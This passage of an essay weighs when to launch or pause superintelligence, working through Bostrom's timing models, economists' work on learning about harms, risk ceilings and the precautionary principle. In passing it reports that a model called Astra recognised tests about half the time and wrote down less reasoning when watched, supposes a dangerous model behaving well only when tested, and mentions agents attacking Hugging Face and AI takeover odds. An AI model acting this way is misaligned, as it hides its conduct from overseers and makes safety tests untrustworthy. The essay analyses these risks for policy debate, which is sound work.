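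kP/m₁ + 1 > m₀(1 − P)/m₁.

Multiplying by m₁ and rearranging gives the rule. People should launch when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀),

or immediately if it is already lower. The table applies this rule to a system that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone. The last column gives the share of people alive today who would die during the wait, using Bostrom's figure for m₀.

| Rate of safety progress (k) | Launch when risk falls to | Wait | Deaths during the wait |
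|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69%, so it is already low enough | None | None |
| 0.1 | 19% | About 9.5 years | 21% |
| 0.69 | 3.4% | About 3.9 years | 9% |

Slow safety progress is a reason to launch immediately. With a 50% risk, the average person can expect 700 more years of life from an immediate launch. If safety work removes about 1% of the risk each year (k = 0.01), waiting a year cuts the risk by half a percentage point. This adds 7 years to the person's life expectancy, plus most of the year spent waiting. But a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch takes away about 17 years, so launching immediately is better. If safety work removes about 10% of the risk each year (k = 0.1), a year of it adds about 67 years, so waiting is better. When progress is very fast, waiting is also worthwhile, but the wait is short.

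Bostrom's Appendix A gives the same rule as a launch date. If the risk starts at p₀, the best time to launch is (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)] years from now, where ln is the natural logarithm. His main table states progress as the percentage of the risk removed each year. Removing 10% a year means that k is 0.105, so the table gives a wait of 9.4 years, compared with 9.5 years when k is 0.1. Removing 50% a year means that k is 0.69, and the formula and the table both give a wait of 3.9 years.

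One table entry in the LessWrong copy appears to be wrong. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of 31.4 years, but the table lists 14.3, the same as for an 80% risk. Bostrom's general conclusions don't depend on this entry.

A more serious problem is that his two figures for ordinary deaths don't match. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. In his model 2.5% die each year, because he spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today will die several decades from now. About a third as many people would therefore die during a delay of a few years as his model implies.

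Bostrom's rule still works if m₀ is the current death rate. With m₀ at 0.75% instead of 2.5%, and the risk falling by about 10% a year (k = 0.1), people should wait until the risk reaches about 6%, not 19%. That would take about 21 years from a starting risk of 50%. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the best wait is between 9.5 and 21 years. Bostrom's method therefore supports a longer wait than his basic table suggests.

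### Discounting and caution

The 97% threshold also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one in the near future. Many people care less about benefits the later they come. If they discount each year by 3%, the average person's remaining 40 years count as about 18, and the 1,400 years after a launch count as only about 33. The highest acceptable risk of launching now, rather than never, then falls from 97% to 44%.

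Bostrom also considers people who dislike gambling with their lives. He accepts that few would agree to a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. To model this, he makes each extra year worth less to someone who already has many. The table below gives the waiting times he finds best for a system that starts with a 50% risk.

| Risk removed each year | Basic model | With 3% discounting | Also with life twice as good after launch | Also with risk aversion |
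|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

When safety improves quickly, people who disagree about discounting and caution can still agree on roughly how long to wait. When it improves by only 1% a year, their answers range from no wait to 29 years. Discounting usually favours waiting, because it gives less weight to the centuries of life that a launch might bring. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

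Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the picture, which is fair as a description of the waiting times. But in his model with risk aversion, if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the best time to launch still comes when the system has about a 21% chance of killing everyone. Many cautious people would refuse that gamble, so the model may not capture what they are cautious about.

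### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety work probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before and after developers first have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Researchers can only study weaker systems until then. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it in their research, so he assumes a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

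In Bostrom's first scenario, AGI already exists. The risk falls at 70% a year for 0.3 years, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% a year for five years after that, and then at 2% a year. The best pause lasts 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Both pauses end when Bostrom assumes progress slows down, so their length comes largely from his assumptions about research. The 1.3 years is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but the model isn't independent evidence for Amodei's figure.

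Bostrom then considers a case where people can choose both how fast to reach AGI and how long to pause before launching it. Suppose AGI is five years away, and safety work reduces the risk by only 5% a year until then. If the risk is 50% today, it would be best to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, launching it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. If the risk is 95%, it would be best to take the full five years and then pause for another five.

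This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Its weak point is the expectation that safety work will speed up once AGI arrives. Amodei's argument that the models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much about today's dangers supports that expectation. But the newest models are reportedly harder to monitor than earlier ones. If that trend continues, safety work could slow down just when Bostrom expects it to speed up, and rushing to AGI would be a mistake.

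He doesn't claim that his models justify any particular policy, partly because a real pause may go badly. Pausing too early could make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Regulators might add paperwork without reducing the danger. If chips and algorithms kept improving while developers were forbidden to train new models, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended. He notes that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research, but his waiting times don't account for this benefit or for the risks.

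### Who would bear the risk

Suppose that launching a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and that each survivor would live for another 1,400 years. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so the launch would pass Bostrom's simplest test. This is a fair use of the model, because Bostrom notes that P could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies.

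Discounting gives him a partial answer. At 3% a year, the average value of a life would fall from about 18 discounted years to 1, and the launch would be far from acceptable. But a milder launch that killed 10% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would still be acceptable in every version of his model, even if safety work could never reduce that risk.

The model leaves out the say that Quinn thought people should have over their own bodies. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but under Bostrom's rule, someone who would rather keep the years they have left could die because of an AI launch they opposed.

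People's interests also differ, because someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay that a healthy twenty-year-old probably would. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose if a launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. He thinks a government that gives extra weight to the worst-off should generally prefer an earlier launch.

One could object that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living much longer. If so, the old lose less by waiting and the young have more to lose from a failed launch, so the best wait is significantly longer. Bostrom answers that extra years seem unappealing in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month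 of a remaining year for excellent health.

These patients clearly valued their remaining time, but their answers don't show that they would risk all of it for a chance at rejuvenation. Someone unwilling to give up more than a month of life for excellent health might also refuse a one-in-five chance of dying immediately, though the study didn't offer centuries of youth in return.

### Slow cures and weaker systems

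Bostrom's model assumes that the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds, but new medicines usually need years of trials before companies can manufacture them and get them to patients. Adding a fixed lag hardly changes the answer. If the death rate stayed the same for 20 years after the launch, then with a 50% risk and k at 0.1, the best wait would be 9.6 years instead of 9.5. This is because putting off the launch by a year would still put off the cures by a year, and the cures would still be enormously valuable when they came.

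Assuming a smaller benefit changes the recommended wait much more than assuming a later one. If superintelligence eventually gave people only 20 extra years of life, then under the same rule they should wait until the risk was below 7%, which would take about 20 years. Much of Bostrom's argument for an early launch therefore depends on superintelligence curing ageing.

He defended that assumption on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, released on 19 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, he said a life expectancy of 1,200 to 1,400 years was perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". His paper explains that the calculation leaves people as likely to die from accidents and infections as healthy twenty-year-olds are now, and superintelligence might reduce those dangers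 too.

But IBTimes UK points out that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that people could live that long. The estimate is conservative only if superintelligence can stop ageing from killing people. Someone who gives that a 10% chance should use a much lower average than 1,400 years.

Weaker AI systems might also provide some of the benefits without the same danger. Bostrom thinks they are unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, again because treatments need trials and take time to reach patients around the world. If death rates do change sharply around the arrival of AGI, he thinks they are more likely to rise, for example because weaker systems help people make biological weapons. A rise would favour a shorter pause.

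*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculates how long the best pause would be if, contrary to its assumptions, ordinary mortality immediately fell to the level expected after a successful launch. In the scenario where AGI already exists, with a 50% risk and a 3% discount rate, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a 1.5% discount rate, it would be 14.9 years. The paper also considers what would happen if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Most of them could then expect to survive a 50-year wait, so they might prefer to wait until the danger was minimal before launching.

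Bostrom accepts that such advances could come from specialised uses of AGI without its full deployment. Anthropic has already used an unreleased model to produce a mathematical proof that anyone can read, and a company could search for drugs in the same way. A pause that allowed such uses would harm patients less than one that stopped all use of the model, but it would still leave the public exposed to the dangers of internal deployment.

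### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which takes the impersonal view. If humanity eventually settles other parts of the universe, vast numbers of people could live there for billions of years. Each year of delay wastes some of that potential, but extinction would waste all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses about 1% of its value, so such a delay would be worth accepting if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point.

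The two papers are consistent because they address different questions. In the 2026 models, a ten-year delay matters because many people alive today would die before the launch. *Astronomical Waste* treats ten years as an insignificant part of humanity's future, so almost any reduction in existential risk is worth the delay.

Waiting indefinitely is also risky, because a nuclear war or an engineered disease could destroy humanity in any year spent waiting. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs this risk against the danger of launching superintelligence. The risk from waiting is a state hazard, which accumulates with time, while launching is a step hazard, because the danger comes with the advance itself.

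According to Bostrom's summary of Binder's result, the best time to launch is when safety is improving at the same proportional rate as the background danger accumulates. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and work on superintelligence is raising the chance of a safe launch by 2% a year, waiting increases humanity's overall chance of survival. Once the work raises the chance of a safe launch by less than 0.1% a year, waiting makes survival less likely.

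If the launch risk starts at 50% and k is 0.1, this condition gives a wait of about 39 years, after which the risk is about 1%. With the same starting point, Bostrom's basic model gave a wait of 9.5 years and a risk of 19%. The wait is longer here because humanity is far less likely to die out in a given year than an individual is to die. If the background risk of extinction were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the best wait would fall to about 17 years. People who care mainly about future generations still need to know how dangerous the world is without superintelligence.

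Economists have studied a related choice between growth and survival. Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that richer societies should spend more of their income on health. Once people have plenty, another purchase adds little to their lives, but another year to enjoy what they have is still valuable. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones argued that the same reasoning can justify slowing economic growth or directing more research towards saving lives.

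*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) models a planner who can use AI to make the economy grow faster, but with a constant annual risk of extinction, and who must decide when to stop. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year with a 1% annual risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they spend in it. Another year of growth is then worth 10% of annual spending, while the expected loss from the risk is only 6%, so the planner continues. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their spending. The planner should stop when it reaches ten times their annual spending.

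How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a total extinction risk of about 33%. If the value of extra money falls with the square of income, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a total risk of roughly 4%. Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces ordinary mortality. People with enough money may not want to risk their lives for more of it, but they have a reason to take some risk for a longer life.

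Faster growth might also make humanity safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing this. Growing faster could shorten that period and improve the chance of long-term survival, even if it increased the danger for a while. This depends on societies spending their new wealth on safety, and the competition between AI companies gives some reason to doubt that this would happen in time.

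### Critics of the person-affecting view

Critics objected strongly to Bostrom leaving future generations out of the 2026 models. Zvi, in *AI #156 Part 2*, called the paper "highly disappointing". In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that the paper should have stated its central assumption more prominently. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, pointed to the title, but a reader could easily take its phrase "existing people" as a description of the topic rather than a moral assumption.

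The same reply argued that real governments take an even narrower view, usually giving little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now and relatively little to people in other countries. This fairly describes much policy, but it doesn't show that governments are right. Governments also don't normally decide by adding up expected years of life. For example, no regulator would approve a medicine with a one-in-five chance of killing every patient, even if it might otherwise extend their lives by centuries.

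Another reply in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also apparently his, more modestly treats the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible moral theory, or as one group in a "moral parliament". A moral parliament is a way of deciding under moral uncertainty in which each view gets delegates according to how credible it is, and the delegates negotiate. This prevents the impersonal view from deciding every question simply because it counts so many more lives.

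Readers also objected that people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children. The reply is that this does favour a longer wait, but that people also want their parents to live well, and their parents have less time. Some people would also accept a shorter life to ensure that humanity continues. Because people alive today hold this preference, it can be counted without considering the interests of unborn people.

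If safety were improving by about a tenth each year, the delegates for existing people in such a parliament would want to wait 9.5 years, and the delegates for future generations would want to wait 39. Both groups could therefore support a pause of at least 9.5 years. If safety were improving by only a hundredth each year, delegates for existing people who accepted Bostrom's basic model would want to launch immediately at a 50% risk, and the two groups would have very little to agree on.

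## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

In Bostrom's models, waiting is worthwhile while safety work makes a launch sufficiently less dangerous. But waiting can be worthwhile even if the danger never changes, because the people deciding may learn how large it is. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government could build a dam that would flood a canyon. If it waits, it can still build the dam later, but if it builds now and then learns that the canyon was worth more, it can't bring the canyon back. A government that expects to learn more should therefore sometimes wait, even if the dam looks slightly better on present evidence. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

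Suppose Larch's scan reader has a 90% chance of doing good worth 100 and a 10% chance of doing harm worth 1,000. Launching now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 on average, so Larch would do better never to launch, which is worth 0. Now suppose a test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would lower the value of any outcome by 10. Nine times in ten, the test clears the model and Larch launches it, gaining 100 before subtracting the delay. Otherwise Larch cancels the launch and avoids the harm. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 on average. If the test reveals nothing and Larch launches anyway, waiting is worth −20, because Larch takes the same gamble and also loses 10 to the delay.

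Real tests fall in between. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. If a dangerous model recognised tests at that rate, and behaved well only when it did, a single test would catch it half the time. For Larch, waiting for such a test would be worth 30, provided it never rejected a safe model. Waiting would break even if the test caught one dangerous model in five. Repeating the test would help only if the model sometimes failed to recognise it.

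Waiting is also less valuable if Larch can undo a bad launch. If it could withdraw a dangerous model after only 50 of harm, launching immediately would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, slightly more than waiting for the perfect test.

### Learning before release and learning from use

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Economists have since disagreed about whether slowing down is a good way to learn about AI's harms.

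Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied how quickly different parts of the economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. They found that adoption should start slowly and speed up later, so that harms can come to light before too many businesses depend on the technology. The journal version (2024) adds that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption if its harms are large and grow with its productivity, because society then loses more by adopting it before discovering a fault. Companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they don't pay for all the damage. A single rule for every industry helps, but generally isn't enough to correct this.

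Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that this argument depends on how people learn about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harms come to light over time whether or not anyone uses the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". But some harms may appear only once people use an AI system, in which case delaying adoption also delays their discovery.

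His model has two periods. In the first, wider use makes any harm more likely to appear, and in the second, a planner decides how to continue. Suppose that using Larch everywhere gains 100 a year if it's safe and loses 1,000 a year if it isn't. A year of full use always reveals a danger if there is one, while a year at half scale has only a 50% chance of revealing it. The table gives the average total value over the two years, ignoring discounting.

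| Use in the first year | Larch can withdraw the model | Larch can't withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no later launch | 0 | 0 |
| Half scale | 35 | 10 |
| Full scale | 80 | −20 |

If Larch can withdraw the model, it should launch at full scale. The first year alone has an expected loss of 10, but by the second year Larch knows whether the model is safe, and there's a 90% chance of gaining another 100. If Larch can't withdraw the model, it shouldn't launch at full scale, but a half launch is still worthwhile because Larch might discover the danger while only half the hospitals are committed.

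The chance to learn more can be a reason to slow down, even for a planner who would otherwise launch. If the chance of danger were 8% and Larch couldn't withdraw the model, a half launch would be worth 38 over the two years, compared with 24 for a full launch.

Gans also works out how pessimistic a planner can be and still launch in order to learn. With Larch's figures and a model it can withdraw, the limit is a 17% chance of danger, compared with 9% if nobody could learn from the launch. The formula in his January 2024 draft would give 20%, because it has a minus sign where his derivation requires a plus. Correcting the sign slightly weakens the case for launching but doesn't reverse it.

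The disagreement is therefore about which harms a laboratory can reveal. Gans thinks tests before release work well for medicines and buildings, but less well when AI changes how people behave. In a school, for example, a laboratory study might show that AI makes it harder to assess students and so discourages them, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. In such cases, researchers may learn very little from a long delay before release. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, concludes that the reason to pause is to learn about the harms during the pause.

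But learning from use doesn't always require a public launch. OpenAI learned how far its agents would go from the attack on Hugging Face, though an outside company suffered the harm. The argument for learning from use also assumes there will be a second period in which to apply the lesson. That is reasonable for job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, which are Gans's main concerns, but it fails if the first bad outcome is extinction, because nobody would be left to withdraw the model.

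### Adaptive speed limits

A regulator may not know whether it will learn more by waiting or by letting people use the technology, and the developer may know things that the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning together and recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns more. For example, it might allow Larch into 10 hospitals in the first month and 30 in the second, then set the third month's limit based on what happened in the first two.

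The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. Larch can go more slowly but not faster. This rule makes good use of what Larch knows if, as Koh and Sanguanmoo assume, the company is more willing than society to take risks, either because it captures an outsized share of the gains or because it doesn't bear all the harm. If Larch wants to slow down, that is probably good for everyone, but if it wants to speed up, it may have good news about the model or may just be ignoring other people's losses.

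Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company learns and however keen on risk it is. A few other rules do equally well in the worst case, but the regulator would have reason to abandon them partway through. For example, the regulator might pay Larch to expand up to the limit. Later the regulator would want to cancel the payments, because they discourage Larch from stopping early when it discovers a problem.

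A rule with the best worst case isn't necessarily the best on average, and the proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, they also wrote that the 2023 letter seemed premature in hindsight, since more powerful models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The attack makes the point about harm less convincing, but it is also an example of what people learn by building more powerful models.

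### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

People who want to slow AI development often promise to keep the danger low without falling too far behind rivals. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can do both. The answer depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows.

Like Binder, Gan distinguishes state hazard from step hazard, but for Gan the state hazard comes from existing AI models and the step hazard from each advance to a more capable one. Gan compares state hazard to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain, and step hazard to the danger of each stretch of the climb. Halving the pace of development doubles the time spent at each level, which doubles the state hazard but leaves the total step hazard the same. A complete pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but existing models remain dangerous.

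So slowing down makes people safer only if something useful happens in the extra time. In Gan's model, the monthly danger is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard for each unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time safety research adds about 0.69 to S, both hazards fall by half. The knowledge also reduces the danger from later models, so early research can be very valuable.

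Gan's numerical scenario starts with an AI that can do all of a company's software engineering and ends with one that surpasses top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, by which Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The regulator makes two promises. The first is a risk ceiling, which limits the combined chance of catastrophe from three leading companies to about 4.8% a month. The second is a deadline for each level of capability, which must arrive no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a rival might otherwise catch up.

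Without any safety research, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the companies have to halve it nearly six times to reach the ceiling. If they used all their computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and they would need about 17 months in total. They have 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

That leaves only a little room. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take about 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule and would have to accept more danger or a longer delay. Gan calculates that keeping both is impossible if research is less than 57% as productive as in the basic scenario. Even that threshold is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for building the more capable models.

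Gan then describes a policy that can work. The companies spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follow their original development path a year late. Because they have four times as much computing power as they would have had at the same stage of the original plan, they can repeat the same capability research with 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Between 57% and 69%, he can't say whether any policy would succeed.

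At the 69% level, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. This slightly understates the improvement, because the 75% figure is based on more productive research than the 8% figure. If research is equally productive in both cases, the policy leaves a 2% chance.

Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they would get no services at all for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is small only because Gan expects AI to be much more valuable once the companies have finished. A patient who needed a diagnosis in the first year and died before services began would get nothing from the later gains. If the regulator could be confident that research was as productive as in the basic scenario, it could choose a policy with only 7.5 months of initial safety research. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the value of services over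 five years, including about half of the value in the first two years, and a risk of 8% would remain.

These figures come from the AI Futures Project's worked example and Gan's own assumptions, and he calls them "judgments, not estimates". The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the ceiling were lowered in proportion, Gan's policy would reduce the risk to about 0.6%, for the same loss of services. Some people who would accept that 13% loss to avoid a 75% risk might not accept it to avoid a 10% risk.

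The result also depends on early knowledge continuing to protect later models. If half of it became useless as models improved, the policy would fail even if research were as productive as Gan assumes. Amodei's case for gaining an extra year or two also depends on safety research being productive, because a year of research that doesn't work would add very little safety.

Bostrom's more detailed model favoured moving quickly to AGI and pausing there, because he expected safety research to become much more productive. In Gan's scenario, an immediate 12-month pause is best if safety research stays equally productive. Moving the freed computing power into safety work would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Delaying the pause helps noticeably only if research on later models is much more productive and earlier knowledge also loses its value. Even if productivity triples and half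 of the knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is month 9, which lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%. By about month 17, such a pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and there is little development left to make safer.

### The precautionary principle

Regulators often have to decide before anyone can put reliable numbers into a model like Gan's. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. *The right way to regulate AI*, in the Oman Observer, describes the principle as a call to slow down and learn more if an activity could cause irreparable harm, and attributes it to the signers of the 2023 letter.

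Cass Sunstein, who joined Vermeule in arguing that inaction doesn't excuse governments, thinks a strong version of the precautionary principle is useless. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he points out that precautions create risks of their own. A regulator that must prevent any activity that might do serious harm can't approve a medicine with unknown side effects, but it can't keep the medicine off the market either, because patients might die without it. Sunstein thinks people miss this conflict because they concentrate on the risks that come to mind most easily. In the dispute about AI, someone who pictures an attack on a hospital will think precaution means withholding the model, while someone who pictures a missed tumour may think it means launching it.

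A weaker version avoids this problem. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, a lack of full scientific certainty isn't a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein doesn't object to this version, but it doesn't specify how much to give up for safety. A government could accept it and still reject every proposed pause as too expensive.

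The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a stronger but narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argues that people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when they can't assign reliable probabilities, the alternatives have unacceptable worst outcomes, and they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. He also counts only realistic threats, so that nobody has to prepare for every disaster they can imagine.

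Advanced AI may meet the condition about probabilities, since estimates of the danger range from a few percent to 75%. It's much less clear that people care little about the gains. A healthy person with a comfortable life might be content without superintelligence, but someone dying of an incurable disease has a great deal to gain. Under Gardiner's principle, the case for holding back is therefore clearer when the benefit is a better shopping assistant than when it's a cure.

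In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel responds to Sunstein by requiring consistency. The standard of evidence used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out because of the harm it could cause. Suppose a government bans a model because it could plausibly cause a catastrophe. If the ban could just as plausibly lead to one, perhaps by leaving people without a defence against an engineered disease, the principle doesn't support the ban at that standard of evidence. The government would need a stricter standard that only one of the dangers meets.

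Sunstein himself later proposed a narrower principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Building on Arrow and Fisher's idea of option value, he argued that it makes sense to pay extra to avoid irreversible harm while knowledge improves. Here the precautionary principle and the Larch calculation both lead to the question of how much a society should pay to keep its choices open.

### Who has to prove what

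When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has to prove their case. In the United States, a company must normally show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Most software companies can sell a product first and answer for any harm later. The 2023 letter called for safety protocols ensuring that AI systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is closer to the rule for medicines.

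The launch of Astra shows how much it matters who has the burden of proof. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. These results would have been a reason to withhold Astra if OpenAI had needed to prove it was safe, but a reason to let the launch go ahead if a regulator had needed to prove it was dangerous.

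One argument for making a developer prove its model is safe is that it knows the most about the model and can test it most cheaply. Another is that if a developer can launch a model unless someone proves it is dangerous, the developer has a reason not to look too closely for dangers. But a developer that must prove safety has a reason to choose tests its model will pass, so someone else should choose at least some of them.

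The standard of proof should depend on what is at stake. In the one-off Larch example, the harm would be ten times the benefit, so launching is worthwhile if the chance of danger is below about 9%. If the harm were a thousand times the benefit, the chance would have to be below about 0.1%. Ordinary testing can't easily show that the chance is that low. Even for a fault that appears at random, Larch would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one trial in a thousand. That confidence isn't justified if the model can recognise the trials.

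Requiring proof of safety for the most dangerous systems may amount to banning them until testing improves. Some people would welcome that, but they should call it a conditional ban rather than a short pause. Requiring proof of danger has the opposite problem, because the clearest proof may be a disaster.

### Whether a pause would last for ever

The argument for waiting assumes that people who wait can still go ahead later. In Arrow and Fisher's example, a canyon left alone can still be dammed later, but a pause in AI development might be harder to reverse. Bostrom worries that it could become entrenched. An agency created to enforce a temporary halt would have staff and a budget that depended on the halt continuing, and politicians might not want to be responsible for lifting it just before an accident. If the pause never ended, humanity would lose whatever advanced AI could have provided,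 and the option to go ahead later, which justified waiting, would have had no value.

An economic argument from November 2026 is that lost investment would be hard to restart. Investors who had put billions into data centres might refuse to do so again after a government stopped them from using the results. Chip factories take years to build, and researchers who moved to other fields might not return.

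Gan's optimistic figures depend on investors continuing to pay for new chips during a pause. In his scenario, a company that pauses for 12 months at the start, then goes back to using half its computing power for capability research, reaches the final level only about five months late, because its computing power keeps growing during the pause. If investors stopped paying, that growth would slow or stop. The pause would then delay the benefits for longer, and companies would have less spare computing power for safety research when development resumed.

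But slower growth in computing power would also make it less likely that a pause would end in the sudden advance Bostrom feared. If a shortage of money slowed the restart, people would at least have more time to notice problems.

A pause on training also wouldn't end the industry's income. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue between a supporter and an opponent of a pause, the supporter explains that companies could keep running the chatbots people already use. Rodriguez argues that businesses and scientists have barely begun to use what today's models can do. Investors might pay less for companies that couldn't train better models, but they would still have a reason to fund data centres to run existing ones.

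Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, replies to such fears that a permanent stop is unlikely. There's good reason to agree with her about a worldwide stop, because it would have to survive changes of government in every country able to train advanced models, while the potential profits remained and the necessary chips probably became cheaper. It's easier to imagine a pause that lasts 20 years when two would have been enough. For someone who is seventy when it begins, that may be little different from a permanent stop.

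Deaths during a pause are irreversible even if the pause ends on time, so someone who wants to avoid irreversible harm can't treat every delay as the safe option.

### End dates and tests

Two ways to stop a pause from becoming permanent are to give it an end date and to let it end when models pass certain tests. The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* suggests that the United States and China agree on a "red line" that would start a pause and "green lines", the methods of control they would need to see before ending it. The supporter concedes that this plan might turn into more extreme opposition to technology, but thinks there are ways to make this less likely.

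In Gan's scenario, rules that fix how companies use their computing power also fix when new capabilities arrive, so everyone knows how long the delay will be but not how much danger will remain. One such rule reserves 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. A version with slightly different shares makes development take 30 months instead of 18. If the safety research achieves nothing, this slowdown raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with dangerous models for longer. An end date has the same weakness, because the companies resume when it arrives whether or not they've learned anything.

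If companies must instead keep the danger below a ceiling, the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. The delay lasts 12 months if the research is as productive as Gan assumes, 25 months if it's half as productive, and 52 months if it's a quarter as productive. A country that had agreed to a one-year pause might still be pausing in the fifth year, with rivals catching up and patients still waiting. There would then be strong pressure to make the tests easier.

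If a pause has an end date, development resumes unless officials act, so those who want a longer pause have to win the argument again. A pause that lasts until a test is passed continues by default, and a regulator can prolong it by never approving the results. Vague tests make this easier. A pause until AI is "safe" could last forever, while a requirement that outsiders fail to steal a model's weights in a six-month trial gives a company a definite goal. But a developer may train a model to pass a definite test without fixing the fault the test was supposed to reveal.

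A delay can combine the two, as Anthropic's did with a January date that the company could extend. When the developer decides whether to extend it, the delay is only as strict as the developer wants. A legislature could instead have a pause end on a fixed date unless an independent body renewed it, and require that body to publish what it had learned in the previous months and what it expected to learn in the next few.

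This would make it harder to continue a pause out of habit, because a model's danger alone wouldn't justify an extension. The extra time would also have to offer some prospect of reducing the danger or learning something that could change the decision. If Larch's safety team asked for a fourth month, it would have to name the test it wanted to run and say which result would make it launch.

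## What does one actor's restraint achieve if others continue?

Larch could spend three months making its scan reader safer and still protect hardly anyone if a competitor launched a similar model in the second week. Opponents of holding back often argue that someone else will inevitably release a similar system, so withholding it changes nothing.

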